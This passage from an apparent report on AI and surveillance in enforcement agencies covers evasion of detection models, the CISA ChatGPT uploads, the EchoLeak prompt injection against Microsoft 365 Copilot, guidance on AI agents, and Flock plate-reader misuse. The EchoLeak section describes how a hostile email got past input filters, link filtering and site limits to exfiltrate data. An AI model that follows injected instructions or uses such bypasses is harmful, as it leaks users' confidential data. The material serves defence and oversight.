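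A less similar model would work better. If model 2 were 3a + 5c, it would also give the roofer 11, but disguising round numbers would not affect it. If he knew both models, he would have to satisfy both at once. He could disguise one round number and file the late report on time, or give up the deduction for one van. Either would cost him 4, which is four times as much as before, but he could still evade detection by changing his return. Invoices from his customers would be harder to defeat, because no change to the return alters them.

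In the experiments on tabular data described earlier, attacks often fooled systems that combine many decision trees, even when the attackers had planned their changes on a substitute model. The trees all vote on the same record, so an attacker can treat them as a single model.

### When a sensor or supplier disappears

Redundancy also has to keep a service running when part of it fails. Sentinel-1's two radar satellites each repeated their path every 12 days, so together they covered coastal waters about every six days. One of them, Sentinel-1B, stopped operating in December 2021.

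Suppose Iker fishes in the reserve for three days, and two satellites together image it at regular six-day intervals, on a schedule he does not know. The chance that they image the reserve during his trip is 50%. Radar detects 60% of boats his size, so his risk of detection is 30%. If one satellite is lost, the service continues, but images come every 12 days and his risk falls to 15%. If Iker learned the schedule, he could fish between passes and avoid being imaged at all.

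An agency that relies on a commercial AI model faces a similar loss if the supplier withdraws or pauses the model or goes out of business. The agency has three main fallbacks. Backup plans of this kind also appear in EU law, though only in general terms.

**Manual work.** Paolo and colleagues processed 753,030 radar images over about five and a half years, or roughly 380 a day. A country responsible for 1% of them would have about four a day, which one analyst could search by eye at two hours each. But each image has more than 700 million pixels, and an 18-metre boat is smaller than the finest detail it shows, so the analyst would probably find large ships and miss boats like Iker's. The agency should run a trial to measure which vessels analysts find before it has to rely on manual search, and keep enough trained staff to do the work.

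**An earlier version of the model** helps if an update has introduced a fault, provided the agency has kept the old version and is allowed to run it. The old version may need new settings. Paolo and colleagues had to recalibrate their detector for five periods because the satellite images changed over time. For one satellite, n was 14 in 2017 and 22 in 2021. In the earlier example, the old setting would have put the threshold at 10 + 14 × 2 = 38 instead of 54, and the detector would have marked more patches of rough sea as ships. An old version also still has any weakness that evaders have already found.

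If the agency switches to a second supplier, the new model will need its own threshold, just as Sentinel-1B needed an n of 24 and Sentinel-1A needed 22. The agency can set the new threshold by running both models on the same cases for a few weeks. It also needs to keep its data in a format that both models can read, and to have a contract that requires the current supplier to give enough notice before withdrawing for the agency to switch.

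Two suppliers may still depend on the same company. If each service is down 2% of the time and the failures are independent, both are down at once 0.04% of the time, or about three and a half hours a year. If half of each service's downtime comes from a cloud provider they share, both are down at once at least 1% of the time, or nearly four days a year. The global ship-detection study used Google's cloud to process the images and distribute the results, so a second satellite would not have helped during an outage there.

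## Confidential data leaving through government AI assistants

Confidential data can leak while staff use an AI assistant. Unlike the training-data leakage in Rotterdam, this exposes the documents staff are working on now, which in an enforcement agency include tip-offs and files on open investigations.

Two events in 2025 show the main ways confidential data leaks. The head of a US security agency uploaded sensitive documents to a public chatbot. Researchers found that an outsider could make Microsoft's office assistant send out confidential data by emailing one of its users.

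### The uploads at CISA

In May 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala became acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US government networks. CISA's parent agency, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), blocked ChatGPT for most employees at the time, out of concern that outside systems could retain or reuse sensitive information. Gottumukkala asked for an exception soon after he arrived and got one.

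That summer Gottumukkala uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. None was classified, but they were marked "for official use only". Politico broke the story on 27 January 2026. Its sources were four DHS officials, according to TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026). They said security sensors had detected the uploads and raised several alerts in the first week of August alone. Senior DHS officials then reviewed whether the uploads had harmed government security or broken department policy, and went through the material with him.

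The alerts revealed the uploads but did not stop them. The default block on ChatGPT would have prevented them, but the person who made them had an exception. An agency that has to grant exceptions could keep part of the block in place, for example by letting the user type questions but not attach files.

CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, responded that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited", Hansen reports in *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception*. She also said that he last used it in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees had too, according to The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*. In the published parts of her statement, she does not deny the uploads.

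If he stopped in mid-July, the sensors may have raised the August alerts because they examined the traffic weeks late, or one side may have the dates wrong. An audit trail with the time of each upload and alert would show which happened. A delay of several weeks would itself be a weakness, because an agency that wants a supplier to delete a file needs to ask quickly.

Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February to ask for copies of the documents, the reasons for the exception, any guidance on its scope and the findings of the review (Grassley, 2026). He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, about removing the files. The outcome of the review was unknown when the story was first reported. By the end of February, DHS had moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters, according to Axios' *CISA acting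 director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026).

The harm is also uncertain. The Independent warns that data entered into the public version could reach the app's nearly one billion users. For that to happen, OpenAI would have to train a model on the documents, the model would have to memorise them, and someone would have to extract the memorised text. The extraction attacks on ChatGPT described earlier make this possible, but the copy on OpenAI's systems is the more direct risk, because an intruder or a dishonest OpenAI employee could read it without any of those steps.

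### An email that could draw data out of Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a user's own emails and files. It uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches for relevant documents and adds their text to the language model's input along with the question. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found a flaw it called EchoLeak: an email from a stranger could be among those documents, and instructions hidden in it could make Copilot place confidential data in a web request to the attacker.

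Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw, that the victim had to use Copilot for ordinary work before it would retrieve the email. The victim did not have to click on anything, and afterwards would have seen at most what looked like a display fault.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished the fix in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June (Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*). Aim Security told SC Media that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, which counts as critical (*Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*). Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything, because it had fixed the flaw on its own servers. Its advisory described the flaw as "AI command injection" (The Hacker News,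 *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*).

Microsoft was in the best position to look for exploitation, but its customers would have found the claim hard to check, because an attack would have left the victim almost nothing to notice and the stolen data would have passed through one of Microsoft's own services. The claim's reliability therefore depends on the quality of Microsoft's records for the months before the fix.

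Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection led to concrete data theft from a product in real use, although the only known thefts were demonstrations by researchers. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, writes that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. Those attacks needed the user to click a link. EchoLeak did not, so the years agencies have spent teaching staff not to click suspicious links would not have helped against it.

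### Why prompt injection works

Suppose an officer at the fictional tax authority asks an assistant to summarise the roofer's correspondence. Software combines the authority's standing instructions, the officer's question and the roofer's letters into one text. The model uses all of that text to predict what should come next. If a sentence in one of the letters reads like an instruction, the model may act on it, because it receives instructions and data in the same form.

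Database programmers faced a similar problem and largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that a name typed into a form cannot become a command. Reddy and Gujral point out that ordinary language has no fixed structure that software could check in this way. Training a model to give priority to its operator's instructions makes many injections fail, but this priority is learned behavior, and unusual wording may get around it.

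Unlike a company, which can ignore email from strangers, a tax authority has to read what taxpayers send it. The roofer could use an injection to try to make the assistant send him the authority's notes on his case, which is data theft, or leave the cash jobs out of its summary, which is evasion. Theft requires what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Evasion requires only the attacker's text and an officer who trusts the summary, so blocking the assistant from sending data out does not prevent evasion.

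### What an assistant can reach

Copilot can read the user's emails and any file the user has permission to open, so an attacker can use an injection to steal at most what that user can access. Each answer can expose only the data Copilot retrieved for it, but a malicious email may stay in the mailbox and affect many answers.

Suppose the officer works on 60 returns, but her account can open all 6,300 that the risk model flagged. An injection could eventually reach any of them. Limiting her account to her own 60 would cut the number of returns at risk by 99%, whether or not any filter detected the attack.

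Users often keep permissions they no longer need, as with the IRS users who kept access to 38 datasets after their entitlement ended. Before agencies had AI assistants, a forgotten permission did little harm until someone remembered the folder and opened it. An assistant may search that folder every time its user asks a question, so an agency should review permissions before it turns one on.

Narrow permissions can hinder investigative work. An officer may need to search thousands of returns to discover that two firms have claimed the same invoice. The authority could provide that search in a separate tool that does not read incoming mail, so that no single model handles both private data and an attacker's text.

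The problem with the CISA uploads was where Gottumukkala sent the documents. In the published accounts, nobody disputes that he was entitled to read them, so narrower permissions would have done little to prevent the uploads.

### Approved tools, contracts and labels

DHS had its own chatbot, DHSChat, configured to keep users' inputs inside federal networks. If Gottumukkala had used it, the contracting documents would have stayed there, but he still asked for a public tool. Coyer's *Cyber chief turns to ChatGPT as public AI tools tempt executives* describes the same temptation to use public tools across companies and government, and Irish departments have also found staff using unapproved ones. An approved assistant has to be good enough that staff have little reason to use anything else.

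If an outside company runs the approved tool, the agency relies on the contract to protect its data. The contract should specify how long the supplier keeps inputs, whether it may train on them, who may read them, and how soon it must report a breach. The retention period greatly affects how much the supplier holds. If officers submit 1,000 documents a day, a supplier that deletes them after 30 days holds at most 30,000 at a time, compared with 365,000 after a year if it keeps everything.

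A contract does not guarantee compliance, as CBP learned when Perceptics copied travellers' images against the rules. An agency can ask for evidence of deletion, but it cannot easily prove that no other copy exists. Very short retention also removes evidence that investigators might need, so the agency should keep its own record of what staff submitted. A contract would not have prevented EchoLeak, because the organisations using Copilot had approved it.

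Document labels helped little at CISA, where Gottumukkala uploaded files despite their sensitivity markings. A label can prevent an upload only if software checks for it and blocks the file. Software could also keep labelled files out of an assistant's search results, which would have reduced what an attack like EchoLeak could reach.

Staff can also forget to apply labels. If they miss 5% of the 6,300 flagged returns, 315 remain unprotected. When an officer copies a paragraph from a labelled file into a chat window, the label is usually not copied with it. Labels are most reliable when the system applies them automatically, for instance to everything in the audit-selection folder.

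### Filters for incoming text

Microsoft already had a classifier that looked for injected instructions in Copilot's input, but the EchoLeak email got past it because it read like normal business correspondence. Such a filter faces the same trade-off as a morph detector. If the tax authority receives 20,000 messages a day and the filter has a false alarm rate of 1%, it will withhold about 200 honest messages from the assistant each day. Staff who spend five minutes reading each one will need about 17 hours a day in total.

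Attackers can also try again. If a filter catches a share p of malicious messages and an attacker sends n of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − pⁿ.

The table applies this formula to three assumed catch rates. It treats each attempt as independent.

| Filter catches | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
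| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A run of blocked messages should alert the agency, so an attacker may not get 1,000 attempts on the agency's own system. But anyone who can buy the same commercial assistant can practise on their own copy and send the agency only the attack that works. An agency should ask how a filter performed against people who knew about it and were trying to defeat it, because a high catch rate on a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence that it would stop them.

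### Separating outside text from private files

Reddy and Gujral propose marking text from outside the organisation so that the model reads it but ignores any commands in it. This may make injections fail more often, but it still depends on the model treating marked text as intended. A stricter measure is to keep outside messages away from the assistant when it works with internal files. Microsoft's fixes reportedly included an option to restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

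That option suits a department whose work is mostly internal. It would remove much of the benefit for a tax authority, because its officers most want summaries of letters from taxpayers.

The authority could instead divide the work between two models. The first reads the roofer's letter, has no access to any other file, and fills in a form with the date, the amount in dispute and one of ten standard reasons for writing. The second can search the authority's records but sees only the form. An instruction in the letter might still make the first model enter a wrong amount, but it could not reach the second model, because dates, numbers and fixed choices cannot carry an instruction. Adding a free-text box to the form would remove this protection. The officer would have to read a letter herself whenever it did not fit the form.

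### Closing the way out

An output filter examines the assistant's answer before the user sees it. Copilot's filter removed links to outside sites but missed those written in one particular way. A second control limited which sites the answer window could contact, but the researchers got around it using an approved Microsoft service that passed requests on to other addresses. The same email got past all three of Microsoft's defences.

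The researchers looked for a weakness in each control and combined what they found, so multiplying the separate miss rates would have understated the risk, as in the radar example. The combination would presumably have kept working until Microsoft repaired the flaw.

Blocking all outside links and images is a stronger control because ordinary software enforces it, so it works even if the model follows every injected instruction. It is slightly less convenient for the officer, who has to open a company register herself instead of clicking a link. If the agency allows some addresses, it should check whether any of them forwards requests elsewhere.

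An output filter could also look for the data itself, such as taxpayer numbers. This helps more with records in a standard format than with an informant's letter, which an assistant could paraphrase.

An agency with limited time should start by blocking outside links and reducing permissions, because neither depends on a model or filter detecting an attack.

### The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

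An AI agent can do more damage than an assistant that only answers questions, because it can send emails, change records or run programs. On 1 May 2026, CISA announced joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may be safer.

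Read literally, this recommendation rules out an agent that works through taxpayers' files. But the agencies also give advice for high-stakes actions, which suggests they expect some organisations to go further than they recommend.

In one scenario, an agent handles purchasing and has wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and, through it, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under the trusted agent's name. An attacker could exploit an agent with the power to close tax audits in the same way.

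To limit such damage, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, the fewest permissions its task requires, and credentials that expire. The system should check those permissions at every request, because an approval given at start-up may later be out of date. Agents should use only tools on an approved list, and operators should be able to restore an earlier version. The agencies also recommend filters against prompt injection, but say that input controls only partly reduce the risk.

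An agent should need human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each approval takes a minute, approving everything would take about 33 hours. Limiting approval to the 60 most serious actions reduces that to one hour, which leaves the reviewer time to read what they are approving.

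The agencies also suggest that a second agent check new tasks against policy. This check is weaker if both agents use the same model and read the same text, because one injection might fool them both. A fixed rule, such as a ban on closing an audit without an officer's signature, does not have that weakness.

The guidance contains little evidence of how well these measures work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that tests of agent security are immature, that their results can change with small differences in wording, and that they only partly reflect real use. They recommend starting with small, clearly defined tasks and extending an agent's access gradually. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), CISA and the NSA led further voluntary guidance in October 2026, but it concerns the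 closed environments in which developers test their most advanced models.

In the May guidance, the agencies say that agents should have no write access to logs and that a person should approve any request to delete log entries. They also warn that agents produce long, repetitive logs in which important events are hard to find. Full logs can become another store of confidential data, because they may contain every prompt and every document the agent retrieved. An agency could reduce this risk by recording each document's reference number and version in the main log and keeping any copied text in a separate store that fewer people can open.

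## Flock licence plate readers: intrusion, misuse and audit logs

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, supplies AI cameras that record passing vehicles, along with the software that police use to search those records. Outsiders have gained access to some of its devices, and police officers with valid accounts have used the network to follow former partners. The system logged those officers' searches, but in several departments nobody read the log for months.

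### From a passing car to a police alert

A Flock camera photographs each passing vehicle, and image recognition software reads the plate, even at night or in heavy rain. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Police have abused Flock cameras*, the record holds the plate number, make, model, colour and any distinguishing features, along with the exact place and time. An officer who does not know the plate number can search by description instead. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* gives the example of a green sedan with a flag sticker on the bumper.

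*How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that Flock told the Post it had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities and recorded 20 billion plate scans a month. That is about 5,500 scans per camera per day. Each agency decides whether to share its cameras with others, and officers do not need a warrant to search the scans. One driver who looked up the searches for his own plate found that each had covered between 11,235 and about 98,000 devices, WDRB reports.

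Officers can also put a vehicle on a *hot list*, and the system alerts them whenever a camera detects it. The software checks the plate number and issuing state against the list, gives each reading a confidence score and drops weak matches, according to Police1's *Flock sets 7-day default for ALPR data, adds mandatory misuse safeguards*. Flock reports fewer than nine errors per million alerts, but this figure includes only errors that people reported. Police in Colorado stopped several drivers because cameras had failed to distinguish a zero from the letter O. The hot list itself can also be wrong, so Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says officers must verify each alert before they stop anybody.

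### What outsiders reached

In November 2025, the security researcher Jon Gaines published a study of a Flock camera bought second-hand. With physical access to the camera, he could read its internal data and install any software, according to Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?*. Flock responded that an attacker would need physical access and detailed knowledge of the hardware. Its security chief, Chris Castaldo, later said that this camera had never been with a customer and had missed the automatic updates that working cameras receive. He called the findings legitimate but of low severity.

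The need for physical access is a weak barrier when a device hangs beside a public road. In 2026 a group calling itself stegan0gram illegally took down a camera that was in service, copied its data and shared it with 404 Media and WIRED. The camera stored an encryption key alongside the files, so the encryption did little to protect them. The group extracted more than 27,000 video clips and found that the camera had taken over 1.6 million images in 21 days, or nearly one a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Flock seeks to have security researchers' map of Flock cameras taken down* (2026). Castaldo's point about missed updates does not obviously apply here, because this camera was working for a customer. A stolen police account can still expose more than a stolen camera, because it can give access to records of traffic across much of the country instead of on one road.

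In late 2025, anyone who found the right addresses could watch live video from at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras without a password or physical access to a device. These cameras follow people as well as vehicles. A reporter for 404 Media confirmed the exposure by walking in front of two of them in Bakersfield, California, while watching himself on the livestream. Flock blamed an isolated configuration problem that it said affected very few devices.

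The researcher Joshua Michael found a flaw in Flock's website that let him retrieve a database of 335,701 device locations without logging in. The database includes planned and decommissioned devices, so the working network is smaller. Jalopnik's *Flock Forces Website Showing Camera Locations To Shut Down, Because 'Transparency Matters'* counts 175,269 plate readers in the database, along with 44,116 cameras that can turn and zoom and 27,341 audio sensors. It also reports that the flaw exposed the live positions of police cars and individual officers.

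A criminal could use the camera locations to plan a route that evades them. The locations would not have helped him much, since volunteers had already mapped over 140,000 plate readers from several makers. Officers' live positions would be far more useful, because he could tell when a patrol was near.

Michael reported the flaw on 13 November 2025 and wrote twice more before Flock replied. The company apparently fixed it in January, after he published his findings. His copy of the data dates from December, so the flaw seems to have stayed open for weeks after his first warning. When he put the locations on a public map in September 2026, a contractor for Flock demanded its removal on trademark grounds. FIRE's *Flock is using trademark law to silence critics* reports that a day later Flock's lawyer accused him of unauthorised access instead.

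Flock wrote in January 2026 that nobody had ever hacked its cloud platform and that no attacker had ever accessed customer data. Outsiders have nevertheless reached things they should not have, which is probably what a police department reading the statement wants to know about. The statement may be true on a narrow reading, since a stolen camera is not part of the cloud, Michael was not a criminal, and Flock may regard the locations of its devices as its own data rather than its customers'. Michael points out that Flock either knew about his copy and kept quiet or never noticed it. If it never noticed, its assurance about other intruders is worth less, because it would depend on the same monitoring.

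Intruders can also get in with stolen passwords. Benn Jordan, who makes videos about Flock's security, found a post on a Russian-language forum that appeared to offer US police accounts with nationwide access. *Multi-factor login* requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough. Flock said that 3% of its police customers had declined to turn it on, and the company made it mandatory only in August 2026. If 5,000 agencies used the network, 3% would be 150, and an intruder would have needed only one password from any of them.

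### Officers who tracked people they knew

A second login step does not prevent misuse by officers who are authorised to use the system. By August 2026 the Post had found at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of or charged with misusing plate readers, 46 of them on Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on current or former partners, those people's new partners, or women they wanted to meet. By late September the Post's count had reached at least 100 police employees, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026).

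A police chief in Georgia looked up the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. He often texted the former girlfriend about where she had just been, and she paid mechanics to search her car for a tracker. A judge refused her a restraining order because she could not prove that the stalking was ongoing. The log of his searches could have helped her prove it, but she had no access to current entries, and the chief ran the police force that had access. State investigators arrested him in November 2025, and he died before trial.

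David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, called the number of cases "infinitesimally small" next to the hundreds of thousands of police officers in the country. The 46 Flock cases amount to about 0.03% of the system's 140,000 active users, but they include only officers who were caught. The count doubled in under two months as reporters and departments looked harder, so it reflects how often people check more than how often officers misuse the system.

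The ways in which cases came to light support this:

- In Milwaukee, a woman checked her plate on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs released under public records laws. Prosecutors then charged an officer over 179 searches for her and a former partner, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed*.
- Reporters at the news site TCPalm noticed odd patterns in one department's audit data, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*.
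- In Shively, Kentucky, an audit found that an officer had made 2,048 searches for two vehicles linked to his former partner, WDRB reports.
- In Albany, Georgia, Flock's own software flagged signs of misconduct, and the department fired five officers.

### What a log entry can and cannot tell a reviewer

If an officer searches for his former wife's car, the log records the time, his account, the plate, the number of cameras searched and the reason he typed. In the logs that Louisville police released, the reason was often a single word and the entries did not show what the search found, according to WKYU's *Louisville police share data with national immigration dragnet* (2025). From such logs, a reviewer can see when the officer searched for the plate, but not what he learned or whether a case existed.

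The reason is the weakest part of the entry because Dale writes it himself. The Milwaukee officer typed "investigation" all 179 times. A Florida officer accused of looking up his estranged wife's car more than 700 times gave reasons that included "Drugs/Narcotics", according to FOX 13's *Flock adds new guardrails*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found reasons such as "LMAO", "idk" and strings of random letters, as well as more than 6,300 searches marked "TBD", according to IBTimes Australia's *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'*.

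Flock replaced the free-text search reason with a list of offences in late 2025. This prevents entries such as "LMAO", but the foundation argues that it also makes improper searches harder to spot, since a false "motor vehicle theft" looks the same as a true one. Improper searches hardly stood out under the old system either, at least in Joplin, Missouri, where campaigners found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and fewer than 3% had a link to a criminal case.

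The name in the log can also be wrong. A Louisville detective gave his password to a federal Drug Enforcement Administration agent for their joint drug cases. In early 2025 the agent used it for immigration searches, against city policy and without the detective's knowledge, according to Louisville Public Media's *A DEA agent used Louisville’s Flock camera database for immigration searches* (2025). The log recorded these searches under the detective's name. Local reporters noticed them only because the agent had stated his purpose, entering "Immigration" 27 times and the initials of a federal deportation office 123 times. Multi-factor login would make sharing a password harder, but the detective could still have passed on the code.

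Even a complete and accurate log may not settle why an officer ran a search. A former sheriff in Idaho had searched for his wife's car several times a day. He said he was testing the system's reliability, and the state attorney general's office decided it could not prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

### Why Indianapolis missed thousands of searches

On 23 September 2026 prosecutors in Indianapolis announced charges against five police officers. One appears to have searched 3,759 times in ten months for vehicles used by his wife and two acquaintances. Prosecutors say another arrived at a woman's gym within an hour of her at least nine times in one summer. A third is accused of searching for his ex-wife's plate more than 1,000 times using a colleague's access. The Post reports that the colleague had logged in on the officer's laptop, while WOWO's *Five Indianapolis police officers charged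 in alleged misuse of Flock camera* says the officer used a superior's laptop. In either case, his searches would probably have been logged under the wrong person's name.

The department had officers watch a training video, accept a user agreement, click on a warning at each login and enter a reason for each search, according to Indiana Public Media's *Five Indianapolis police officers charged for misusing Flock cameras* (2026). None of these safeguards checked whether officers followed the rules. Police chief Tanya Terry said the department did not regularly audit searches until recently. It discovered the misuse after one officer reported himself, and a wider audit then found the rest. The prosecutor, Ryan Mears, credited the Post's reporting with starting much of this, although Terry said the department had begun investigating before the newspaper called.

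A simple check that flags anyone who searches for the same plate more than 20 times in 30 days would have caught the officer with 3,759 searches. He made about 12 searches a day. If he divided them evenly among three plates, he searched for each about four times a day and would have triggered the check early on the sixth day, with about his 61st search.

The rule would also flag detectives who are watching a suspect, so a supervisor has to look at the case file before accusing anyone. And it would miss Dale if he searched for his ex-wife's car only once a week. A random sample is better at catching him. If a supervisor checks a share p of all searches against case files, the chance that the sample includes at least one of Dale's n improper searches is

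1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a supervisor checks a random 5% of searches and Dale makes 52 improper ones in a year, there is a 93% chance that she checks at least one of them. If he makes ten, the chance is 40%. In a department that makes 100,000 searches a year, a 5% sample means 5,000 checks, or about 420 hours of work at five minutes each. The supervisor must compare each sampled search with something Dale did not write, such as a crime report that mentions the plate. If she reads only the reason he entered in the log, his improper searches will pass the check.

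Departments also need to decide who checks the reviewers. In Milwaukee, an internal-affairs detective who had investigated a colleague's misuse of Flock now faces charges himself and, according to a criminal complaint, used the system to watch someone. A police chief who misuses the system may supervise everyone with access to the log. Sending a copy of the log to a prosecutor or city auditor would help in both cases.

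### How a hash chain reveals changes

The officers in these cases do not seem to have altered the log, since their searches were still there when somebody looked, but an intruder or a corrupt administrator might try to. A *tamper-evident log* makes changes detectable, though it does not prevent them. It usually relies on a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Changing one character of the text gives a different code.

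In a *hash chain*, the code for each entry also covers the code before it. If Eₙ is entry n and H is the hash function, the entry's hash is

hₙ = H(Eₙ, hₙ₋₁).

In a toy version, each entry's number is the three digits of the plate. The entry's hash is the last three digits of the sum of that number and seven times the previous hash. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses zero.

| Entry | Officer and stated reason | Plate | Calculation | Hash |
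|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dale, "investigation" | 482 | 482 + 7 × 0 = 482 | 482 |
| 2 | Dale, "drugs" | 715 | 715 + 7 × 482 = 4,089 | 089 |
| 3 | Reyes, "stolen car" | 306 | 306 + 7 × 89 = 929 | 929 |

Plate 715 belongs to Dale's ex-wife. He persuades an administrator to change it to 615 in the second entry. The sum is now 615 + 3,374 = 3,989, so the hash should be 989 instead of 089. If the administrator changes only the plate, anyone who repeats the calculation will see that the hash does not match the entry.

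A more careful administrator would also recalculate every later hash. The third becomes 306 + 7 × 989 = 7,229, or 229, and the altered log is consistent again. But if the city auditor received the latest hash, 929, on the evening of the searches, she can detect the change by comparing it with the log's new final hash, 229. She would also detect the deletion of the third entry, because the log would then end in 089.

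Real hash functions cover the whole entry, including the name, time and reason, and produce much longer codes. In the toy version, the administrator could easily invent a different entry that leads to 929, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with a sound modern hash function.

The auditor's copy protects only the entries made before she received it. If she gets a hash once a day, the administrator has up to a day to change a new entry unnoticed. The hash also cannot restore the original plate, so the department needs a separate backup of the log.

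The hash chain also cannot show that a reason was true. If Dale types "drugs" when he wants to know where his ex-wife is, the chain will preserve the false reason unchanged. It would also have preserved the Louisville detective's name on searches he did not make. A hash chain is therefore a good addition to regular review, but in Indianapolis it would have achieved nothing unless someone read the log.

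### The August 2026 changes

Flock did not let agencies require a case number for every search until July 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In April 2026 it added Audit Assistance, an optional tool that looks for suspicious patterns such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by off-duty officers. About a third of customers had turned the tool on by 13 August, when Langley announced that both it and case numbers would become compulsory. Engadget's *Flock tries to make its cameras harder for cops to misuse* (2026) reports that he told The Verge "we got this one wrong" about case codes.

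Much of the package was not yet compulsory in early October:

| Change | Timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Mandatory since August 2026 | Officers can still share codes or open sessions |
| Audit Assistance | Required by the end of 2026 | Each agency reviews its own officers |
| Automatic lockouts | Announced in August, linked to Audit Assistance | An administrator can restore access |
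| Case codes | Required by the end of 2026 | Officers can enter a real but unrelated case |
| Seven-day image retention | Recommended default since August | Existing customers keep their current periods |

Police1 reports that Flock will introduce the lockouts, while Langley said in his announcement that the company had already introduced them. Agencies have until the end of the year to activate the tool that flags users, so many officers probably do not face lockouts yet.

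Automatic flagging is the best supported of these measures. It led to the dismissals in Albany, and Langley says that recent reviews contributed to several arrests. These are Flock's own accounts of its product, but flagging suits the known cases, which often involved hundreds or thousands of searches for a few plates. Unlike an ordinary log, a lockout can also stop the misuse while a supervisor investigates.

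The tool will sometimes lock out honest officers. If it wrongly flagged 1% of Flock's 140,000 users each month, 1,400 of them would lose access, perhaps while searching for a missing child. An agency could reduce the harm by having an administrator on call at all hours. Administrators should review each alert before restoring access, though they may stop reading alerts if many are false. FOX 13 notes that Flock's changes don't require agencies to conduct their own regular audits. Langley has asked state legislators to require these audits, as thirteen states already do.

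A case number is useful only if someone checks it, because Dale could copy the number of a real burglary case from a colleague's desk. The software could make this harder by checking the department's case system to confirm that the number exists, that Dale works on that case and that the plate appears in the file. Indianapolis now requires a case number or a dispatcher's incident number, plus a crime type. However, Mears doubts that many of the proposed safeguards would have prevented what his office found.

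Agencies can bypass the code in an emergency, and the system then flags the search for review. That seems a reasonable compromise, because an officer looking for a kidnapped child may not have a case number yet. But a dishonest officer attracts less attention by entering a false code than by using the bypass, so reviewers should also check searches that used a code.

The August package also lets an agency decide which offences outsiders may investigate with its cameras. A city could allow searches about theft and block those about immigration, according to Scripps News' *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*. If Louisville had applied the same limit to its own accounts, it would have blocked the agent's searches as he labelled them, but he could still have chosen another label.

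Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm that is fighting plate readers in court, calls the changes "window dressing" because officers still decide whom to search for. His organisation wants police to get a warrant before searching. That requirement would have stopped most of the officers described here, since a judge would have asked for evidence of a crime. Christian Quinn, a former police commander who advises agencies and technology companies, objects that most searches are urgent and a warrant would delay them. A possible compromise would let officers look for a vehicle immediately but require a warrant to see where it has been over several days. Dale could still find out where his ex-wife's car is now, so the department would also need to flag repeated searches.

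Some governments have cut back instead. The governor of Texas blocked police departments from spending state money on Flock cameras, and Fort Wayne, Indiana, took its 36 cameras offline. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) describes a wider rush by governments to control plate readers they had installed hastily.

### Keeping images for a week and logs for years

Shorter retention limits how much of a person's past an officer or intruder can see. In a lawsuit in Norfolk, Virginia, one driver learned that 176 cameras had recorded his car 526 times in roughly four months, a little over four times a day. At that rate, the system would hold about 130 records of his car under a 30-day limit and about 30 under a seven-day limit. But a shorter limit would do little to hinder an officer who checks a plate every day, because he sees each new record before the system deletes it.

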